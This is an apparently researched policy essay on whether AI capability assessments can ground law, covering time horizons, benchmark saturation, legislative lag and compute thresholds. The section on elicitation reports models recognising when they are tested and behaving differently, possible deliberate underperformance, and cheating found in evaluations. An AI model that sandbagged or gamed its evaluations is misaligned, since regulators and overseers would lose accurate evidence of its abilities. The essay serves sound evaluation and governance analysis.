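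Ten attempts are too few for a court, though. If a model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success about 35% of the time, so two competent testers would disagree about whether the model had crossed the line in roughly 45% of cases. To guard against chance results, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success always meets that requirement under the paper's chosen interval, Clopper–Pearson, however many attempts fail, so the safeguard has no effect. A regulator would need many more attempts and would have to decide how many successes count, which brings back the argument over a number.

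The paper describes the floor as preliminary and meant for setting thresholds, not for deciding whether a company may release a model. No existing law would enforce the floor.

### Why there is no floor for biological risk

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than their cyber thresholds. All describe significant help for people with limited expertise or resources. Yet Anterola and colleagues found that they could not set a floor.

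The main obstacle to assessing the risk of biological attacks is that there are almost no past cases to study. Police reports, breach records and vulnerability databases give at least a rough idea of how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the paper puts their base rate at effectively zero. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed at each stage of an attack, but there are too few real attacks to check those estimates against.

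The tests also cover the wrong stages. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and a group must complete all of them. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and troubleshooting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, the best models score about 52%, against about 22% for human experts. But an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to deliver the weapon, and a model that answers questions helps less with those. Large gains in knowledge may barely change the chance of success as long as the practical stages remain hard. The paper treats this protection as temporary because design tools and automated laboratories are making those stages easier.

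Trials in which people plan an attack with and without a model come closest to measuring the whole process. Anthropic has run such trials and had set a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may not be real. It would be hard to defend a legal duty that applied at 2.00 but not at 1.97.

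The paper does describe what a floor would look like. It would apply when a model substantially raises the chance of a successful attack, even after allowing for uncertainty, and when the increase comes from the practical stages and not from knowledge that models already supply. Someone would first have to organise a panel of biosecurity and weapons experts to estimate the effect at each stage, using a method that all the companies accept. (The paper handles automated AI research separately, with a threshold for the rate of progress.)

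### Time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure general ability on a single scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. A figure in hours is easier for a legislator to interpret than a percentage on a benchmark.

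*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff calculate the figure. They pay professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. They then connect the model to suitable tools, adjust the set-up on a few practice tasks, and run the model six times on each task in the main set. Finally, they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

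A model with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person at tasks that take people two hours. Its success rate varies across those tasks and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

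In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is fast compared with the pace of legislation. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

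AI models are also improving on work that is harder to score, but they are weaker at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A law whose duties began at, say, a 24-hour time horizon would depend on the measured level of the horizon, which is less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of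 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A developer would have a fair complaint if its model was just below a legal limit under last month's tasks and just above it under the new ones.

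Researchers also disagree about whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they make models look far more capable than they are, because tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than the ones people do at work. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, not 27. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

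I would not conclude that METR's figures are wrong.

Both sets can be right, because they describe different work, and a law has to specify which kind matters. Breaking into a network may resemble METR's tasks more than it resembles a research job, since the attacker knows at once whether the attack worked. The 50% success rate is also a choice, and a criminal who can try twenty times may be happy with a model that succeeds one time in ten.

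Regulators can't determine where the cut-off should be from a capability scale alone. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike degrees Celsius, lack even intervals. A regulator can say that a 32-hour model is ahead of a 16-hour one, but not that the gap equals the one between 8 and 16 hours. A limit of 24 hours would need a separate argument that something dangerous begins there, and nobody has made one.

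### Tests wear out

The strongest models are the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on METR's tasks that too few were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. The estimate of its time horizon therefore ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By May 2026, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

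METR has since added harder tasks, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time. That could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer shows differences between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models how this happens. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, the useful part of a benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions, which only a few experts can write. Models beat people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, less than eighteen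 months after its release.

Test scores can also rise without any gain in ability when questions leak into training data or developers tune models to a test's format. In Esposito and Zhang's model, such exposure makes a question less informative even if it is suitably difficult. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests, because a company pays the full cost of a better benchmark while much of the benefit goes to others.

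Saturation harms some legal rules more than others. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, is no longer much use for ranking models because the best ones solve about 93% of it. But it could still show clearly that these models had crossed a legal threshold of 60%. Saturation becomes a problem when a law has a higher tier, or when a developer has to show that its model lacks some greater ability, because even a perfect score on an easy test can't show whether a model has that ability.

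### When a model does worse than it could

Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In the 32-step cyber test, performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of it levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. If a legal test doesn't fix the token budget, a tester could change the result by choosing a different one. Fixing the budget prevents this, but the test will then understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

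A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers report in recent *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models, that frontier models increasingly do this. Anterola and colleagues think it could explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in the biological trials. If so, the dip is a product of the trial and doesn't measure the model's ability to help a real attacker.

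Evaluators have ways to look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning before release. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. But part of METR's confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist. An outside evaluator can't easily rule out that a developer trained a model to do badly unless the developer tells the truth about the training or gives the evaluator enough access to check.

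Because of these problems, a model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe. Companies have sometimes responded by treating a model as if it had reached a threshold when they weren't sure. Anthropic applied its lower chemical and biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it was. A law could do the same by applying duties unless the developer shows that its model falls below the threshold. That approach suits duties such as stronger security, which are a relatively small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. It would be much harsher for a ban on release, because a developer might never be able to prove with present tests that its model is below the threshold.

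### Who should run the tests

Developers are the obvious choice to run capability assessments, since they know how they trained the model and have the computing power to test it thoroughly. But they have a commercial interest in results that show limited capability, and this can affect the tests even if they falsify nothing. For example, a developer can stop at a smaller token budget or spend less time on the set-up.

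An outside evaluator has less reason to do this, but depends on what the developer shows it. For example, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

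Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, adding to the risks that worried METR. He also argued that more access gives evaluators a clearer view. Both points seem fair, but a court could hardly uphold a duty based on evidence that the regulated company had chosen to remove,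 and a company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite the evaluator back. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the stricter independence required of bank examiners.

A public body could have a legal right to what METR had to negotiate for, and could show a judge confidential evidence without publishing it. It would still need people who understood the evidence. METR's specialists said their view of the possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research changed several times as they received more detail. Officials who saw only the first batch of documents might have reached a different conclusion.

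Staffing could be the harder problem. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it doesn't get to every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a measurement included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. A nonprofit can skip a release, but a regulator whose findings trigger legal duties can't fairly test one company's model and ignore its rival's. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview shows that a government institute can test a leading model on a demanding task, but not that it could test every model for every dangerous ability before each release.

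Developers could run a standard test with a fixed budget, and a public body with full access to the model and the power to demand records could repeat a sample of the results. Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions secret while they are in use, publish the procedures, and place the testing under independent, publicly funded governance. Heron's developer would then know in advance how the test worked without being able to train for it. On appeal, a court could let an independent expert inspect the forty networks in confidence.

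## How long does it take for an assessment to become a rule in force?

Evaluators can test a model in a few weeks. US states have taken one to two years to go from the first text of an AI safety law to the day its main duties apply, and parts of the EU's AI Act will have taken more than seven years. Better tests would hardly shorten this, because most of the time is spent passing the law and phasing it in.

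### From a finding to a bill

Testing takes weeks. Measuring a METR time horizon takes at least one or two, and METR's study at Anthropic took 11. Publication often adds little delay, since developers tend to release system cards along with their models. The remaining stages are drafting the rule, adopting it, phasing it in and enforcing it for the first time.

The early stages went quickly for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The company announced the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that this announcement motivated her to support the Great American AI Act. She and Jay Obernolte released their discussion draft about two months later, on 4 June. By April, Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democratic partner. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, they introduced its safety provisions as a separate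 bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Then progress slowed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, which is why its authors split it up. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and called the effort "a frustratingly slow process". By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

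The bill came less than four months after the announcement, and nobody knows how long it will take to become law.

### The dated cases

California was the fastest. According to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a senator introduced S.B. 53 on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and it became law on 29 September. It took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026, although some provisions start a year after that, according to the National Law Review.

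California's AI safety act has the clearest link to an expert assessment, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the law as reflecting the work of the group that wrote the report. The final report came out in June 2025, just over six months before the first binding duties took effect. The bill was already five months old when the report came out, so the delay would have been longer if the report had had to prompt a new bill.

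New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Legislators amended it in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The official record of Illinois S.B. 315 is misleading because the bill dates from 24 January 2025, when it was about predatory lending. Senators later replaced the entire text with the AI safety act and passed it on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The legislature finished work on the bill eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the act's duties, including safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, start on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review. Only annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements start a year earlier.

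Illinois could move this fast partly because it copied other states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Copying saves drafting time, but it also carries over old thresholds. President Biden's executive order used the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the figure will be more than four years old when Illinois starts to require frameworks from the companies it covers.

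The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added one after ChatGPT became popular, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The final regulation is dated 13 June 2024. Duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

The SAFE AI Act has the longest known phase-in of the federal proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

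| Law or bill | First AI text | Adopted | Main duties apply | Text to adoption | Adoption to duties | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | 38 months | 14 months | Passage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 38 months | 42 months (originally 26) | Phase-in |
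| EU AI Act, high-risk products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 38 months | 50 months (originally 38) | Phase-in |
| California S.B. 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months | Passage |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months | Phase-in |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | By May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | Less than 2 months from the Senate vote | 18 months | Phase-in |
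| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | June 2026 | Not enacted | None yet | 6 months so far | Not yet known | Passage, so far |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | November 2026 | Not enacted | None yet | Not yet known | 18 months for most measures | Not yet known |

The first penalty under any of these laws will come later than the dates in the table, since a regulator has to notice a breach, investigate it and hear the company's side.

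### How the EU moved its own deadlines

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems because of their use, such as screening job applicants, or because they are safety parts of products such as medical devices. The duties do not depend on a finding about a model's capabilities, but they show that a legislature can fail to keep a date it has written into law.

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Until that week, a company selling hiring software could not be certain whether it had to comply in August 2026 or in December 2027.

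The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready on time. Companies could have followed the standards to show compliance, and the authorities would have supervised the companies. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date would sharply raise costs and put the effective start of the duties at risk. The original phase-in of 26 months had been too short. The new phase-in for high-risk uses is 42 months, longer than it took to negotiate the whole Act.

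The lag is even longer for some systems. A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. These older designs have no deadline to comply unless they are intended for public authorities, in which case they must comply by 2 August 2030, more than nine years after the Commission's proposal.

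Steptoe notes that the amendments did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, so the EU's duties on frontier models, which are triggered by capability, kept their timetable. The postponement does make other dates in the Act look less certain.

The same regulation also contains one of the EU's quicker AI rules, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation's recitals refer to the widespread use of such systems since the EU adopted the AI Act. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation's adoption. Providers can comply using existing safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, without waiting for a European standard. The ban probably took effect sooner partly for this reason and partly because few politicians would want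 to defend a delay.

Like the EU, California has delayed AI rules. Its governor signed a bill in 2025 to postpone the state's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

### What eighteen months can mean

If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of *L* months between assessment and rule. In November 2026, METR estimated *d* at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would double five times during an 18-month lag, growing about 32-fold. METR's original 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean roughly sixfold growth over the same period.

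| Lag | Example | Growth if d = 3.6 | Growth if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A short round of testing and review | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | Phase-in of California S.B. 53 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | Phase-in of New York's RAISE Act | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | Phase-in of Illinois S.B. 315's main duties | 32 times | 6 times |

By the time a rule starts to apply, the best AI models can be very different from the ones legislators had in mind. If a legislature adopts a rule when the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours, and the rule starts to apply 18 months later, the best model at the faster rate would by then have a horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work for a skilled person. At the slower rate, the horizon would be about 160 hours, or four weeks of work.

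Growth compounds during the delay between assessment and rule, so a disagreement about the doubling time matters little if a government can act within a month, but a great deal if it takes 18 months. With the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated in January 2026, growth over 18 months would be 18-fold instead of 32-fold.

These figures cover only phase-in, so the growth over the full assessment-to-rule lag would normally be larger.

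Time horizons don't measure risk, however, so a 32-fold increase does not make a model 32 times as dangerous. A model might have been able to do a harmful task long before the increase, in which case the longer horizon adds little danger, or defenders might use the same models to repair their networks. A long horizon is also little evidence that a model could help someone with laboratory work.

The trend may change too. The doubling time has fallen by about half since METR's first estimate, so a forecast from early 2025 would have been too low. Growth could slow if developers ran short of chips or money, and it could speed up if AI took over more of the research. Multiplying today's horizon by 32 is therefore too unreliable a way to set a threshold for 2028. It is more useful as a warning that a threshold set at today's frontier will probably be far behind the frontier after a long phase-in.

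### What the delay buys

Some of the delay is useful. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later. During that year, independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties applied. If the phase-in had lasted six months, developers would have had binding duties before there was an agreed way to show that they were meeting them.

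EU legislators have defended delay most explicitly. They justified the later dates for the high-risk rules by the need for standards, guidance and functioning authorities. They also gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four extra months to mark synthetic content, so they could adapt without disrupting the market.

In Congress, procedure causes more of the delay than any decision to give developers time. Splitting a bill between committees lets members with some knowledge of cybersecurity or consumer law examine the relevant parts, but it also gives each committee a chance to hold the bill up. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November 2026 that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

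Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that Congress is waiting for documented harm before acting on AI, as it did with social media, Saxena reports. In September, he and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. By mid-October, Congress had still not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

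The time needed to prepare for a duty depends on what it requires. In Illinois, large frontier developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework. California has required one since January 2026 from companies that meet almost the same definition, so most of them will have had two years of practice, and the wait seems to achieve little. Eighteen months seems reasonable for the independent audits, because auditors have to hire people who understand frontier models, agree with developers on access, and work out what counts as substantial compliance.

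A legislature could therefore start the familiar duties almost immediately and delay only those that depend on a new institution or standard. Illinois did a little of this by starting its ban on false statements a year early. The ban will cover claims about catastrophic risk from January 2027, but it will have less to apply to at first because Illinois will not yet have its own framework requirement.

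### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology call the wider difficulty the *pacing problem*, meaning the gap that opens when a technology develops faster than the law that governs it. The term is in the subtitle of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The usual argument is that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down.

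The claim about technology holds well enough for AI. The claim about legislatures fits Congress better than the states, since Illinois took less than two months to go from a Senate vote to a signed law. The 18-month wait that followed was a policy decision by the Illinois legislature, and a legislature could decide differently.

Acting earlier has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and which is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, lawmakers can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and change is expensive. The AI Act's original proposal is a fair example. The European Commission published it 19 months before ChatGPT came out and did not foresee that the Act would need a chapter on general-purpose models.

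This also makes the lag hard to measure. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the Commission's proposal but 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Counting from the proposal makes the EU look slower, although the models that prompted those duties did not exist then.

A more serious objection is that some existing law usually applies to new technology. The judge Frank Easterbrook made this point about the internet in 1996, arguing that general rules on property and contract would deal with most of its problems. Lyria Bennett Moses developed a more careful version in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She argues that most existing law keeps working when technology changes, and that problems arise in particular situations. A new activity may need its own rule, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies to it. An old rule may also cover too much or too little, or lose its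 purpose.

On this view, existing laws can apply to an AI model from the day it is released, so it is a mistake to count the months until an AI-specific law takes effect. Someone who uses Heron to steal files from a small firm on the day it comes out commits a crime under ordinary computer misuse law. Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018, to restrict ChatGPT about four months after its release. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 28 months after that restriction.

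The objection works well for privacy, fraud and theft, where the law already prohibits the harm and only the tool is new, but less well for the duties that capability assessments are supposed to trigger. Computer misuse law punishes the thief, but it does not require Heron's developer to test the model before release, protect its weights or check who is buying access. The robbed firm might sue the developer for negligence, and that threat may make some developers more careful. But the firm could sue only after the robbery, and a court might take years to decide what a careful developer would have done.

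## What goes wrong when a rule rests on dated evidence?

A compute threshold that is sensible when a legislature chooses it can be wrong by the time it applies. In the same year, it can cover ordinary models that now exceed it and miss dangerous ones because developers have learned to get dangerous abilities out of small training runs.

### One threshold and two models

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP when only three models have been trained with that much compute, and those three are also the best at attacking networks. The rule takes effect two years later. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will by then be 16 to 25 times as large, and many companies will be able to afford a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

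One of these companies trains a model called Plover to handle customer calls in forty languages, using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Plover beats two of the forty test networks that evaluators used on Heron. It poses little danger, but its developer has the same duties as Heron's.

Another company trains a small model, Wren, on Heron's outputs, using only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company lets Wren work on each problem for hours. Wren beats 25 networks, three more than Heron, but the law does not cover it.

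No other compute threshold would fix this. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt Plover, but it would also exempt Heron, which used 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover Wren, along with every harmless model between Wren and Plover. A single threshold can separate dangerous models from ordinary ones only while the models with the most training compute are also the most dangerous.

Whether a dated threshold is too low or too high depends on what the legislature wanted it to do. If the aim was to find the most advanced models, the threshold is now too low and should rise four- to fivefold a year. It is too high if the legislature wanted to cover every model that can rob a small firm. If better methods cut the computation needed for that ability by two-thirds a year, then after two years a developer needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to build what once took 3 × 10^25.

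Erben and colleagues list this choice of purpose among the questions that EU regulators still have to answer. They see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They also give two reasons to raise it: society may learn to defend itself against an ability that was once dangerous, and a regulator can assess only so many models. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, lower it only as a last resort, and use other rules for abilities that have become cheap to develop.

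A threshold that follows the frontier eventually stops restricting Heron, but Heron can still rob the same firms unless they have improved their defences.

### The EU's 10^25 FLOP

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold in 2023. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably meant it to capture models that matched the most advanced ones of the time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best known of those, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training, about twice the threshold.

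Epoch's own list, from mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. Another 22 are probably below it, though Epoch could not rule them out. The total must be higher now. The 33 models came from twelve developers, so in mid-2025 the threshold did not yet cover more companies than the 5 to 15 that the drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter had in mind.

These counts are rough because many developers do not publish their training compute. For some models, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. A model with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, such as Mistral Large, could easily be on the other side of the threshold.

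The threshold now covers models ranging from Inflection-2, a 2023 language model that used about 10^25 FLOP, to xAI's Grok-3, which used 46 times as much. Three of the models on the list generate video, though the Act might not treat them as general-purpose models.

Some strong models are missing from the list. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that reason at length before they answer, are probably below 10^25. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are also missing, and Erben and colleagues cite them as the latest example of developers getting more ability from less computation.

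A regulator would also struggle to plan its staffing. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. A small team could examine 25 models a year with some care, but no team could do that for 2,007.

#### What the Commission's researchers advised

In October 2025, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models under the Act. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. In one of them, Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold to 10^26. Even with reviews twice a year, each new threshold would have to allow for training compute to double before the next review. Erben and colleagues add that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier,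 before developers began to put so much computation into reasoning.

A threshold of 10^26 would have removed most of the models from the list, based on Epoch's mid-2025 figures. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were estimated to exceed it, although Epoch gave no figure for eight of the models. GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 5 × 10^25, would both have dropped off the list within months of their release.

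The relief would also have been short. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80. The central figure roughly matches the number of models known to be above 10^25 in mid-2025, so raising the threshold tenfold would have given the regulator about eighteen months.

Other studies in the collection rely less on compute. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend saving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. A third proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Any of these approaches could cover a model like Wren if enough people used it or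 somebody tested it.

#### Who wants the number changed

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. France had a clear interest, because the only EU developer on Epoch's list is Mistral, a French company, and both of its models would be well below 10^26. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

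Erben and colleagues concede that raising the threshold too far could weaken oversight of powerful systems. They rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, which it has given no public sign of using. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado worries both about covering too many models, which she calls a compliance tax, and about missing some because of distillation. She proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with regular updates by CAISI.

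The Commission told member states in 2025 that it would brief them that September on plans to update the threshold. In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As far as public reports show, the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, three years after the negotiators agreed on it.

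### How the United States chased the supercomputer

The United States has used a numerical threshold to regulate fast-moving computing technology before. In the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to sell a powerful computer to countries such as China, India and Russia, because the same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. The rules measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

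*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for members of Congress, describes most of the changes to the threshold. The figures below for 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits until 2000.

| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous threshold |
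|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 (in force) | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The government raised the threshold seven times, almost a thousandfold in total, but the threshold still often lagged behind the market. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop counted as a supercomputer under the rules. Apple could not sell it freely in about 50 countries until the limit rose in early 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. By 2004, a typical new desktop was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about the limit the 1996 rules had set for civilian buyers in China.

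#### The wait that Congress added

In November 1997, Congress slowed the process down. It worried mainly that the computers would reach weapons programmes. An American computer had turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained sixteen without the required licences.

The new law, as recorded in the U.S. Code, required a company to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another department objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, all the military uses the computers could have, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report.

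In August 2000, for example, the licence threshold rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS. The President sent his report on 30 August, so the notification level could not follow until 26 February 2001, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By then, the President had already announced the next licence threshold, three times as high.

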